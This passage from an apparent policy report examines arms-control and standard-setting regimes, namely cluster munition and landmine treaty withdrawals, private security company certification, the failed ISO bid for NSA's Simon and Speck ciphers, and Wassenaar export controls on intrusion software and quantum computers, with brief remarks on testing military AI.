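Some companies also left the business. Textron stopped making the Sensor Fuzed Weapon in 2016, after unexploded submunitions turned up in Yemen and the United States halted deliveries to Saudi Arabia. The Israeli firm Elbit bought the M85's manufacturer and in 2019 discontinued another of its cluster shells, which the US Army had considered buying. The cluster munitions treaty probably contributed by making the weapons an embarrassment to banks and customers, though falling orders may have mattered as much. For landmines, some of the change came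 before the 1997 treaty, since the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992.

The war in Ukraine showed how limited the effect was. Russia has used both kinds of weapon extensively since 2022, and Ukraine has also used cluster munitions. In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine cluster shells, and President Joe Biden waived the 1% export limit to allow it. The Pentagon said, based on its own tests, that no more than 2.35% of the bomblets would fail. The M85's record in Lebanon gave good reason to expect a higher rate in the field, since these older bomblets had no self-destruct device. Britain, Canada and other members of the Convention said they opposed the weapons, but they could not stop the transfer. In November 2024 Biden also approved sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines.

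### The European withdrawals

Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice on 6 September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. It cited the threat from Russia and argued that "significant advancements" since 2008 had made the weapons safer. In reply, Norwegian People's Aid republished the M85 study with a *Notice of Re-release* (2025), which says that no new cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully alters the study's conclusions. The notice also answers the claim that all weapons leave duds. At a 10% failure rate, 500 missiles with a single warhead each would leave 50 duds, while 500 of the cluster version, with 950 submunitions each, would leave 47,500.

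Five countries then left the Mine Ban Treaty. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in how they defended the alliance's eastern flank. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland, which cited the worsening security situation and Russia's long-term threat, left on 10 January 2026, and Poland followed on 20 February.

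Ukraine, also a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. Norway borders Russia too, but chose in 2025 not to follow its neighbours in withdrawing.

These departures fit the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Russia never gave up its mines, and once an invasion seemed more likely, the states closest to it decided that the harms of restraint outweighed its benefits. But they left openly, after parliamentary votes and six months' notice. The treaty's definition was clear enough that none of them could relabel its new mines as something else.

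## Private security companies: from a Swiss initiative to an ISO standard

Between 2006 and 2015, rules for private security companies in war zones grew from a Swiss diplomatic initiative into an ISO standard. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first brought governments together to agree on a statement of existing law and good practice. Companies then signed a code of conduct, and an American professional society turned the code into requirements auditors can check. No treaty requires companies to follow these texts, but some of the industry's largest customers have made them a condition of their contracts.

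### The four texts

Swiss and ICRC officials began meeting government experts in January 2006, when armed contractors were already common in Iraq. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater opened fire in Baghdad, killing 17 people according to Iraqi investigators. In news reports reproduced by the ICRC, witnesses said the guards had fired without provocation as people tried to flee. Guards said a car had failed to slow down, and one said he had returned fire at Iraqis in civilian clothes.

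A year later, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document. They included the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, but not Russia. *The Montreux Document* (ICRC, 2009) restates the legal duties of states that hire security companies, states where the companies work and states where they are based, and recommends good practices to each group. It creates no new duties and takes no position on whether governments should use such companies. That probably made it easier for a government that relied on contractors, such as the American one, to agree with a government in whose country they worked, such as Iraq's. American and British trade associations supported the document early, according to *The Swiss Initiative comes alive*, an article in the archive of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

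Only states and international organisations could join the Montreux Document, so companies needed a text of their own. *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* (Buzatu, 2015) is an insider's account of how the International Code of Conduct was developed. Work began in January 2009, and 58 companies signed the code in November 2010. They promised to help set up "objective and measurable standards" and independent oversight within 18 months, by May 2012.

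ASIS International, a society of security professionals based near Washington, published the measurable standard, PSC.1, in March 2012, two months early. Its committee had more than 200 members from 24 countries, according to Security Today's *ASIS International Receives ANSI Approval for Private Security Service Provider Standard* (2012). The standard, ASIS International's *Management System for Quality of Private Security Company Operations* (2012), lists them and their employers. Many came from security companies such as Aegis and Triple Canopy, and others from the UN, universities, a supermarket chain and a golf equipment maker.

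A working group of about 40 people included officials from the US defence and state departments, the British defence ministry and the Australian army, as well as staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights First. Another member came from DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the oversight of armed forces and had helped to develop the Code. No Swiss government official is listed. Switzerland had started the process, but by this stage the security industry's largest customers were helping to write the details.

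In September 2015, ISO published ISO 18788, *Management system for private security operations*, based on PSC.1. National standards bodies had approved it, which gave companies outside the United States a standard that was not formally American. ISO 18788 entered a regular review in April 2026. ASIS still maintains PSC.1 separately and updated it in 2022.

### Reporting a warning shot

The requirements became more precise, for example on incident reporting. Suppose a guard on a convoy fires a warning shot at an approaching car and hits nobody.

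The Montreux Document says the government that hired the company should require an immediate report to the authorities, including the official in charge of the contract. It does not specify what the report should contain, and governments are free to ignore this advice.

The Code commits the company itself. The current wording, in ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), requires a report whenever anyone fires a weapon outside authorised training, even if nobody is hurt. Injuries, attacks and traffic accidents also count. The company has to hold an internal inquiry and establish:

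- when and where the incident happened;
- who was involved, with their nationalities and contact details;
- any injuries or damage;
- the circumstances that led to it;
- what the company did in response.

The client receives a copy of the report, but the authorities receive one only where the law requires it. The Code is much more specific than the Montreux Document about the contents of a report, but less demanding about speed because it sets no deadline.

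Under PSC.1, the company must also identify the root causes of an incident, act to prevent a repeat and record any compensation it paid. It must keep the file for at least seven years, and its senior managers must consider incident reports when they review how the company works. ISO 18788 keeps this approach.

An auditor can ask for the file on the warning shot and check that each item is there. But PSC.1 sets no limit on the number of warning shots and no deadline for finishing an inquiry. A company whose guards fire often could meet the requirement if it investigates every shot properly. PSC.1 is a technical standard for how a company manages its guards, with no equivalent of the cluster munition treaty's weight limits or the chemical laboratories' pass marks.

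### How purchasing gave the standard force

The Montreux Document had already advised governments to write requirements on training, weapons and complaints into their contracts, and to consider not choosing a company on price alone. Under its guidance, a government could fine a company that misbehaved, end its contract or exclude it from future ones.

The United States began to do this as soon as PSC.1 existed. Christopher Mayer, the Pentagon official responsible for policy on armed contractors, had been a member of the working group. In ANSI's *ASIS International Releases American National Standard on Management of Private Security Providers* (2012), he said that the Department of Defense had started the process of using PSC.1 to hire security companies. The department later required compliance with the standard in its contract rules for security work abroad. In 2013 the State Department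 said it expected to require companies bidding to protect American diplomats to join the Code's oversight association, provided that enough of the industry joined.

Britain adopted PSC.1 in December 2012, according to ASIS International's *ASIS Standard for Private Security Service Providers Overseas Adopted by UK* (2012). Ministers endorsed it for British companies working on land abroad and said the Foreign Office would hire companies working towards certification. Switzerland used legislation instead, and since 2015 has required companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to join the Code.

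These decisions gave companies a stronger commercial reason to join. An audit is expensive, and a company that pays for one voluntarily may lose business to a cheaper rival that doesn't. Once a large customer accepts only audited companies, the rival can no longer bid for its contracts. The customer solves this restraint problem, which is of the kind described earlier, by making contracts conditional on compliance. The State Department's condition about industry support also shows why early members matter, since a buyer that demands a certificate too soon may have few companies to choose from.

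Bradford's theory explains this case better than it explains weapons. The American and British governments were major customers in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a company can't easily train and vet guards properly for those two customers but not for others. Switzerland bought far too little security to raise standards this way alone. It provided the meetings, a text that rival governments could accept and, later, a home for the oversight body.

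Oil and mining companies have since also become important customers. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) says certification is becoming "integral to client procurement requirements". Several multinational companies take part in the association as observers, and a working group of clients meets every quarter. *ICoCA Newsletter January March 2026* (2026) says the association also expects demand from an EU directive that makes large companies look for human rights abuses among their suppliers. ICoCA has an interest in saying so, but some of its members report the same pressure. On ICoCA's website, *Promoting Responsible Private Security*, the head of a Lebanese company says membership gives the company a competitive advantage.

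### Certification and the oversight association

The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) began work in Geneva in September 2013, 16 months after the deadline in the Code. Governments, companies and civil society groups each have four of the 12 seats on its board, so companies cannot outvote the other two groups.

To obtain certification, a company first hires an outside body to audit it against PSC.1, ISO 18788 or another standard that the board has recognised. ICoCA then looks at the result, together with any further information it needs, and decides whether the company's systems and policies meet the Code. Companies can also belong to the association without a certificate. Its annual report gives these figures for the end of October 2025:

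| Status | Companies | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Certified member | 85 | Obtained |
| Transitional member | 22 | Due within a fixed period |
| Affiliate (no vote) | 70 | No deadline |

More than half of the 177 companies therefore had no certificate, and a client that checks only whether a company belongs to ICoCA may overestimate what membership shows. By early 2026 ICoCA had 189 member companies, and most were now certified, according to its *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). The companies have their headquarters in 56 countries, and more of them work in Iraq than anywhere else.

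Government membership is much smaller. In October 2025, the member governments were Australia, Britain, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United States and Uruguay. Belize joined late that year and Panama in early 2026, according to ICoCA's *Shaping Private Security Governance in the Americas* (2026). Of the ten, only the United States is a great power, although China helped write the Montreux Document.

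All companies, including affiliates, have to report on themselves every year and accept monitoring. ICoCA also handles complaints and visits some companies at work, but it has little money for this. In 2024 it spent about 2.0 million Swiss francs and took in 1.8 million, and the shortfall used up more than half of its reserve. Britain and Switzerland provided 47% of the income and company fees 39%. The United States, whose purchasing helped create the demand for certificates, gave ICoCA about 201,000 francs in 2023 but only 108,000 in 2024, and the annual report does not list it among the donors for 2025.

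### Paperwork and conduct

Most of the public evidence on compliance comes from the association itself. ICoCA counts 57 complaints since it began work, of which 19 alleged a breach of the Code. Fourteen of those 19 arrived in 2025, when it also removed one company. Its annual report lists nine complaints and no removals for 2025, perhaps because it covers only part of the year. These numbers are small for companies operating in 106 countries and territories. That could mean that the guards behave well, but villagers injured by guards may also never have heard of the association, which is based in Geneva.

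In December 2024, eleven years after it was founded, ICoCA carried out what it calls its first field-based review, at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. UN human rights experts had alleged abuses at the mine, where a certified company held the security contract. The reviewers spoke to guards, managers, police and local residents, and found no credible evidence against the company. But they had no mandate to investigate the police, who also provide security around the mine. A certificate covers only one company, and other armed people may pose a greater risk to those who live near a mine.

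Critics of the system argue that auditors check paperwork more than conduct. The Code's definition of certification supports them, since it describes a finding about a company's "systems and policies". Under PSC.1, each company also assesses its own risks and sets its own targets. The OPCW can grade laboratories on samples whose contents it knows, but there is no comparable test of whether a guard would shoot the wrong person in an ambush.

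Defenders reply that certification was always meant to work alongside other checks. The Code calls it "one element of a larger effort" that also includes field audits, monitoring and complaints. Good records also help investigators who arrive months after a shooting establish who was there and what the company did next. An auditor who visits for a few days will rarely see a guard use force, so these records may be the best evidence available.

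This is a good argument for keeping records, but it doesn't show that certified companies harm fewer people. Testing that would require comparing their conduct with that of similar uncertified companies, which have little reason to share their incident reports.

A ministry buying military AI could judge performance more easily, because it can run target-recognition software on thousands of images before anyone is in danger. It wouldn't have to infer performance from the developer's procedures, but it could still adopt the incident file to record errors that appear later.

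### Companies with other customers

Certification can't constrain a company whose customers don't require it. Russia's Wagner Group fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and several other African countries, mostly for governments that did not require it to follow the Code. UN human rights investigators found that Malian troops and foreign fighters widely identified as Wagner's killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in March 2022. Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that the Russian state had fully financed the group. The customer with the most influence over Wagner was therefore the Russian government, which had stayed out of the Montreux talks and was using the group to fight its wars.

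Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a mutiny that June and died in a plane crash two months later. Russia's defence ministry then took over much of the group's work in Africa through a new force, the Africa Corps. Wagner announced its departure from Mali in June 2025, and the Africa Corps stayed. The Code applies to private companies, so it is even less relevant to the Africa Corps, which answers to a ministry.

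The Montreux Document is more useful here. It restates the rule that a state is responsible for fighters who belong to its armed forces, and for companies that act on its instructions or under its control. Russia is bound by that rule even though it has not signed the document. However, a court or another government would have to enforce it, because there is no contract for a customer to cancel.

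## Encryption: how small national delegations stopped two American ciphers at ISO

Between 2014 and 2018, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to add two of its ciphers, Simon and Speck, to an ISO standard. Delegates from several countries, including Belgium, Germany, Israel, Japan and Norway, objected, and the proposal never got out of committee, although no more than eight countries voted against it in any ballot. The United States had far more success with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher designed by two Belgians that it chose in an open competition.

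### How a draft becomes an ISO standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. Each has one vote, regardless of the country's economy, population or number of experts (StandardsPortal, *U.S. Standards System*). SC 27, a subcommittee that ISO shares with the IEC, handles encryption. It had 55 participating countries and 39 observers in August 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The table gives the main stages under the current joint rules (ISO/IEC, 2026).

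| Stage | Who decides | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating countries | Two-thirds of votes, plus experts from at least five countries (four in small committees) |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | Participating countries | Consensus, as judged by the chair; two-thirds of votes may be enough if this is in doubt |
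| Enquiry draft, then final draft | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |

The two final votes exclude abstentions and votes against that lack technical comments. If 22 countries vote on a committee draft, eight votes against can keep support below two-thirds. At the later stages, six votes against are enough to exceed the one-quarter limit.

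In the working group, experts speak for themselves rather than for their countries, so a small country with one good cryptographer can have real influence. Many larger countries send nobody. Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* lists the usual participants in the encryption group as France, Germany, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Russia, China, Belgium and Luxembourg. National bodies without specialists often abstain or approve a draft by default.

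### What the NSA proposed

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data one fixed-size block at a time. It repeats a simple step, called a round, many times. The AES cipher works well on phones and computers, but lightweight ciphers are meant for devices with very little circuitry or power, such as radio tags on crates. The NSA published two lightweight ciphers in June 2013, Simon for hardware and Speck for software. Each came in ten versions, with blocks of 32 to 128 bits and keys of 64 to 256 bits.

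The NSA wanted the US military to be able to buy secure equipment on the commercial market, and it expected more companies to build in a cipher if ISO approved it. ISO approval also helps legally, because world trade rules favour regulations based on international standards. Mitchell (2016), in *Challenges in standardising cryptography*, adds that governments can name an ISO-approved technique in their purchasing requirements, which encourages them to promote their own national designs.

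### The Dual_EC affair

ISO had approved an NSA design before, when it included Dual_EC in a 2005 standard. Dual_EC was a random bit generator, which software uses to make unpredictable encryption keys. It calculated its output from two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Whoever chose the points could keep a secret number linking them and use it to predict later output from a short sample. Nobody else could feasibly work out that number.

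Mathematicians in private industry pointed out this possibility in 2007. According to a Reuters investigation in iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested the agency had deliberately steered Dual_EC through four ISO meetings. Reuters had also reported that the US government paid the security company RSA $10 million to include Dual_EC in a software kit. ISO removed Dual_EC from the standard.

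The Simon and Speck proposal arrived in the autumn of 2014. In the first round of comments, Russia and the United States supported it, while Germany and Norway objected. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, an NSA official called Dual_EC the elephant in the room and said that the agency had apologised and that it was time to move on. After the meeting, the German delegate Christian Wenzel-Benner wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were "very concerned". The Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman later told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers."

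The ciphers' chances suffered because two of their designers, both NSA employees, were also the project's editors. They drafted the replies to other countries' criticisms of their own work.

### What the experts asked for

Cryptographers normally publish a design rationale with a new cipher, explaining their choices and the attacks they tried so that outsiders can focus on finding new ones. The NSA published no security rationale with Simon and Speck, and said it could not release its internal analysis. In 2017 it finally gave ISO a 22-page paper, which relied mostly on published academic work.

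Delegates particularly wanted to know how the NSA had chosen the number of rounds. A cipher's security margin is the share of its rounds that the best known attack cannot reach. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and the best attacks that are clearly better than guessing the key break seven, leaving a margin of 30%. The NSA said it had aimed for similar margins and that every version of its ciphers had a margin above 25%.

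The delegates tried to check this with the paper's own figures. Simon with 128-bit blocks and keys has 68 rounds. The designers reported that a single statistical pattern stays detectable for about 37 of them, and estimated "very conservatively" that combining several patterns extends this by 50%, to 55.5 rounds. An attacker can usually add a round at each end, for a total of 57.5. That leaves a margin of 10.5 rounds, only 15% of the 68.

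The NSA replied that 50% was an upper bound and 25% was more accurate. With 25%, the same calculation gives a margin of 29%. So whether the cipher met its target depended on a percentage that the NSA had changed without showing how it arrived at either figure. The designers had also told one expert privately that a pattern probably existed at 18 rounds, 50% more than the 12 they had reported for the smallest version of Simon. The delegates calculated that no version of Speck had a margin above 18.2%.

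None of this broke either cipher, and later attacks might never use up even a 15% margin.

### The concessions and the ballots

The NSA conceded more readily on block size. After a cipher with *n*-bit blocks has encrypted about 2^(*n*/2) blocks under one key, two encrypted blocks are likely to match, which can reveal something about the data to an eavesdropper. A match becomes likely after about 100 megabytes with 48-bit blocks, 34 gigabytes with 64-bit blocks, and 300 billion gigabytes with 128-bit blocks. Researchers demonstrated a practical attack of this kind on 64-bit ciphers in 2016.

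The editors dropped the 48-bit versions that October and everything below 128 bits in April 2017. The cuts addressed a valid objection but weakened the case for the ciphers, because the NSA had mostly promoted the efficiency of the smaller versions.

Countries voted on three successive committee drafts:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
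| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The draft would have reached two-thirds in the first and third ballots if one opponent had switched sides. Another 26 countries abstained in the first. The draft passed the threshold in August 2017 with Japan, Germany and Israel still opposed, but a two-thirds majority does not automatically mean consensus.

At the next meeting, in Berlin that October, delegates asked the NSA whether it had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. The concern had a precedent from the 1970s, when IBM's designers knew about a powerful attack that academics published only around 1990, and kept it secret after talks with the NSA. The delegates concluded that sustained opposition remained and asked for another draft.

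The last meeting took place in Wuhan, China, in April 2018, with the editors joining by Skype. Of the 16 countries present, eight voted to cancel the project, four wanted a fourth draft and four abstained. The parent subcommittee agreed to the cancellation. Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, publicly called the NSA's behaviour "outrageously adversarial", according to Tech Monitor.

Much of the inside detail comes from Ashur and his colleague Atul Luykx, who both took part and are hardly neutral. But the vote totals don't depend on their opinion of the NSA, and the working group's official reasons for cancelling also include the NSA's refusal to provide more information.

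### The case for the NSA

NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, issued after the proposal failed, makes a reasonable defence. The agency says it knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. It cites more than 70 outside analyses and notes that most voting countries supported the proposal in every ballot. It says the ciphers fell short of an "effective 75%", which probably refers to the later limit of a quarter of votes against. Even the successful ballot, with 32% against, would have exceeded that limit.

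There is also little reason to think that the ciphers contain a backdoor like the one in Dual_EC, because they use only a few simple operations and have no unexplained curve points. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who has often criticised the NSA, doubted that they had a backdoor (Schneier 2018, *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*). The more plausible worry was that the NSA knew of a general weakness that outsiders had not yet found.

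Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers, wrote in 2016 that the opposition was "mainly because of suspicion of the US". A trusted designer would probably have had an easier time, but it too would have been expected to publish a rationale, and the NSA had one ready only after losing a ballot. Countries also gave up little by refusing, because ISO already had two lightweight ciphers, PRESENT from the French company Orange and CLEFIA from Sony. Curtis Dukes, a former head of the NSA's defensive division, told Reuters there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the new ones.

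### A different committee for radio tags

Six months after the Wuhan vote, ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags. These came from SC 31, a subcommittee for automatic identification, such as barcodes and tags. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* lists military uses including tracking supplies, controlling entry to buildings and connecting wearable sensors.

The second edition of the Simon standard, from March 2026, still allows the 64-bit and 96-bit blocks that the encryption experts had rejected (ISO/IEC (2026)). The risk is limited because a tag that sends a few bytes at a time is unlikely ever to encrypt 34 gigabytes. But the objectors won only a partial victory, keeping the ciphers out of the general standard for lightweight encryption but not out of ISO. Drezner's point that a great power can take a blocked proposal to another forum applies even within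 a single organisation.

### Why other countries adopted AES

The Data Encryption Standard of 1977, the American standard before AES, was an IBM design that the NSA had modified. It became the usual way to protect bank communications around the world, even though governments that wanted to control encryption stopped ISO from adopting it in the 1980s. By the late 1990s, its 56-bit key was too short to be secure.

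In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a replacement. Entrants had to explain their design, analyse it against known attacks and give up royalties if they won. NIST accepted 15 designs from about a dozen countries in 1998 and let anyone try to break them. Rival teams had good reason to look hard for faults in one another's designs, and presented their findings at open conferences, including one in Rome.

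Five designs reached the final. Three came from American companies and one from cryptographers working in Britain, Israel and Norway. NIST chose the fifth, Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published a long report on its reasons in October 2000. Rijndael became the American standard, AES, in November 2001. The United States approved AES for classified information in 2003, and ISO added it to its encryption standard in 2005.

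No foreign government had a vote in this competition, yet AES spread to phones, browsers and wireless networks almost everywhere. This was easier because foreign experts could check the reasoning themselves, and many had already tried to break the cipher. The winners also had no connection to the NSA, and companies could use their design without paying. The text of the standard was free too, whereas ISO (2026) charges 181 Swiss francs for the Speck tag standard. Mitchell blames such prices for how widely ISO's encryption standards are ignored.

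American purchasing also helped AES spread. Federal agencies needed products with AES, so large suppliers built it in, and anyone who wanted to communicate with those products had to support it too. The older standard, DES, had spread partly for the same reasons despite its secretive history, so openness is not always necessary for wide adoption. But after Dual_EC, market power alone no longer persuaded the experts at ISO. Some governments, including those of China, Russia, South Korea and Japan, still promote their own ciphers.

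ISO's standards for AI go through the same voting stages, but military AI would be harder to open to outside experts. A good cipher stays secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key, but an enemy who can study a target-recognition model may learn how to fool it. Developers who have seen the test images can also train their software to pass. Defence ministries could still keep the images secret while publishing the test method, the scoring rules and the reasons for each threshold for foreign experts to criticise.

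NIST later held an open competition for lightweight ciphers too, and received 57 entries. In 2023 it chose Ascon, from a team that began at Graz University of Technology in Austria. It published the standard in August 2025.

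## Export controls: shared technical thresholds on hacking tools and quantum computers

An export control list sets out which goods and technologies need a licence to leave a country. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which maintains the main international list for conventional weapons and related technology, added an entry on hacking tools. The entry also covered ordinary security research, so the members had to amend it four years later. After Russia began blocking additions to the list in 2022, a group of European countries and their allies instead adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment.

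### A shared list and 42 national laws

The Wassenaar Arrangement is named after the suburb of The Hague where governments agreed in 1995 to create it. According to its own history, it replaced COCOM, a body of 17 countries that had restricted trade with the communist bloc during the Cold War. Russia was one of the 33 founding members. The 42 current members include the United States, India and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China.

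The members keep a munitions list, with 22 main entries such as tanks and warships, and a dual-use list of civilian products with military uses, from special materials to aircraft engines. An experts' group works on proposed changes, and the members decide on them by consensus, normally once a year. Their discussions are confidential. As in the Australia Group, each government applies the lists through its own law and decides for itself which exports to license, so two members can agree on what a hacking tool is but disagree about whether to allow its sale to a particular police force.

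### The 2013 control on intrusion software

In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted British and French proposals to control surveillance technology. One of the new entries covered "intrusion software". The intended targets were companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Both sold governments software for spying on people's computers and phones.

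The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. Exporters needed a licence for the systems that create, deliver or operate such software, but not for the software itself. They also needed one for the "technology" required to develop it, which in export law includes technical explanations.

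Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw that lets a stranger take over a German company's router. To convince the company, she writes a short program that gets past the router's defences and runs a harmless command. This program meets the definition of intrusion software. She could send the program itself without a licence, but an explanation of how she built it would count as technology for developing intrusion software, and the company may need that explanation to fix the flaw. Yet she could have published the explanation for everyone, including criminals, because the controls exempt information in the public domain.

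Experts involved in the talks told the legal website Just Security that they meant to curb the trade in commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that researchers often use. But companies had to follow the text. Just Security also reported that VUPEN, a French firm that sold exploits to governments, announced it would supply only approved agencies in approved countries. The control's supporters probably welcomed this, but it shows that at least one exploit seller read the entry more broadly than the negotiators did.

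The wording became a major dispute when the United States tried to put it into national law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule in May 2015 and received what Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) calls a "deluge of public comments". Some objections concerned how the bureau planned to apply the control, but many were about the Wassenaar text itself. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies said the definition covered legitimate products, including protective software that "hooks" into a computer system and modifies its code. The control on technology would also have covered proofs of concept like the Boston researcher's, and automatic tools for finding flaws.

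Speed was another worry, since defenders in several countries often have to share information about an attack while it is still under way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) records fears that the rule would stifle the international exchanges needed to deal with new threats. American law made this worse, because explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as an export, even if both people work in the same office.

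The bureau withdrew its draft, and the American government asked the other members to reopen the text. In April 2017, an industry coalition that included BSA, the software companies' association, supported the request and asked for controls that would "reach only their intended targets" (BSA, 2017). Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws who took part in the talks that year, wrote in The Hill that every other member had already put the 2013 control into its national rules.

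In December 2017, the members agreed that the controls on technology "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'", so the Boston researcher can now explain the flaw to the router company without a licence. A second note preserves each government's right to check that exporters comply. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change partly because investigators also need to share the control software behind botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The United States put the amended control into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed to the control.

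Under the amendment, whether someone needs a licence depends on why they share information and with whom. If the researcher sent the same explanation to a broker who sells exploits, she could still need a licence. Attackers and defenders use much the same code, so a purely technical description was unlikely to distinguish between them.

Security experts could have pointed this out in 2013. The original text needed the consent of the United States, but the people most likely to notice the problem probably never saw the draft, because the talks were confidential. Australia, by contrast, had tested inspections with chemical companies while negotiators could still change the treaty. A control on military AI could easily repeat the mistake. A program that generates images to fool target-recognition software would be useful to an enemy, but the army that owns the software needs the same program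 to test it.

### Counting qubits and errors

Russia has used its veto to block updates to the dual-use list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates Dual-Use Control List*. France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden responded with national controls on new technologies. Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and Norway adopted some of the same controls.

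The United States followed with its own rule on 6 September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) describes the rule as consistent with what several partners had already done and as "the product of extensive discussions" with them. Some smaller states therefore legislated first, but that doesn't show who chose the numerical thresholds.

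The entry on quantum computers combines two measurements. The first is the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. The second is the error rate of an operation called a controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate, which flips one qubit only if another is 1. An exporter needs a licence if the machine falls into any of these rows:

| Qubits | Average C-NOT error rate |
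|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100–199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200–349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350–499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500–699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

An error rate of 0.01% means one faulty operation in 10,000. The rate matters because a useful program needs many operations, and one fault can spoil the result. If errors occur independently, a program with 1,000 C-NOT operations has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of running without a fault. At an error rate of 0.6%, the chance is only about 0.2%.

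The limit is looser for larger machines because they can correct some of their errors. They spread one unit of information over many physical qubits, so they can find and repair a fault in one of them. A small machine has few qubits to spare, so it falls under the control only if its error rate is extremely low. The bureau calculates that the error rate a machine can tolerate levels off at about 1% once it has around 2,000 qubits.

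The control starts well before a quantum computer can outperform a conventional one. Simulating 34 perfect qubits requires storing about 17 billion numbers (2³⁴). At 16 bytes each, they take up 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server. The bureau argues that a machine of this quality shows a high level of sophistication and could be scaled up, but it doesn't explain why the line is at 34 qubits rather than 30 or 40. The steps between rows are also somewhat arbitrary. A computer with 99 qubits and an error rate of 0.05% needs no licence under this entry, but adding one more qubit of the same quality would bring it under control.

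Even so, an exporter can apply this entry far more easily than the one on intrusion software. It counts only qubits that the operator can fully control, that work to specification, and that can all interact with one another, directly or indirectly. It excludes quantum annealers, a different kind of machine used mostly for optimisation problems. The manufacturer knows the figures this entry uses, and an outside laboratory with access to the machine could measure them again.

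Many quantum computers work only when extremely cold, so the rule also covers refrigerators that provide at least 600 milliwatts of cooling within 0.1°C of absolute zero for more than 48 hours. Weaker refrigerators mostly serve basic research, although the bureau admits that the distinction "is not clear-cut". Other entries cover some chip-making tools, metal 3D printers and the know-how for making an advanced type of transistor.

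### A reward for matching controls

The American rule requires a licence to export these items to any country, including allies, but exempts exports to countries that have adopted equivalent technical controls. *Commerce Department Adopts Sweeping Changes in U.S. Export Controls* (Ward, Townsend and Lo, 2024) describes this as "an entirely new type of license exception". A company can ship a controlled item to a qualifying country, or from one qualifying country to another, without applying for a US licence each time.

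Countries qualify for the license exception item by item. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), Italy and Britain were the only foreign countries that qualified for metal 3D printers on the first day. Finland joined them 11 days later and Norway on 1 November. Australia and France qualified for low-temperature chips but not for the signal amplifiers in the same entry. A country that copies only part of the text gets only part of the benefit, so it has good reason to match the technical wording closely.

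The licence exception rewards compliance, as in the earlier drone example, but the reward is fairly small for close partners. American officials already presume they will approve licences for exports to most Wassenaar members, so the exception mainly saves paperwork and waiting. They presume they will refuse licences for exports to China and Russia. The countries that qualified on the first day had changed their laws before the United States published the exception, so it can't fully explain their decision unless American officials had promised it in earlier talks.

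The bureau put the rule into effect immediately and asked for comments afterwards, which gave the industry less chance to stop it than in 2015. But it had already made allowances for researchers. Temporary residents earn more than half of the degrees that American universities award in quantum science and related fields. The bureau thought requiring a licence for each employee from a country such as China would be "devastating" to progress, so it let companies share quantum technology with these employees and report on it once a year.

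### From national lists to an EU list

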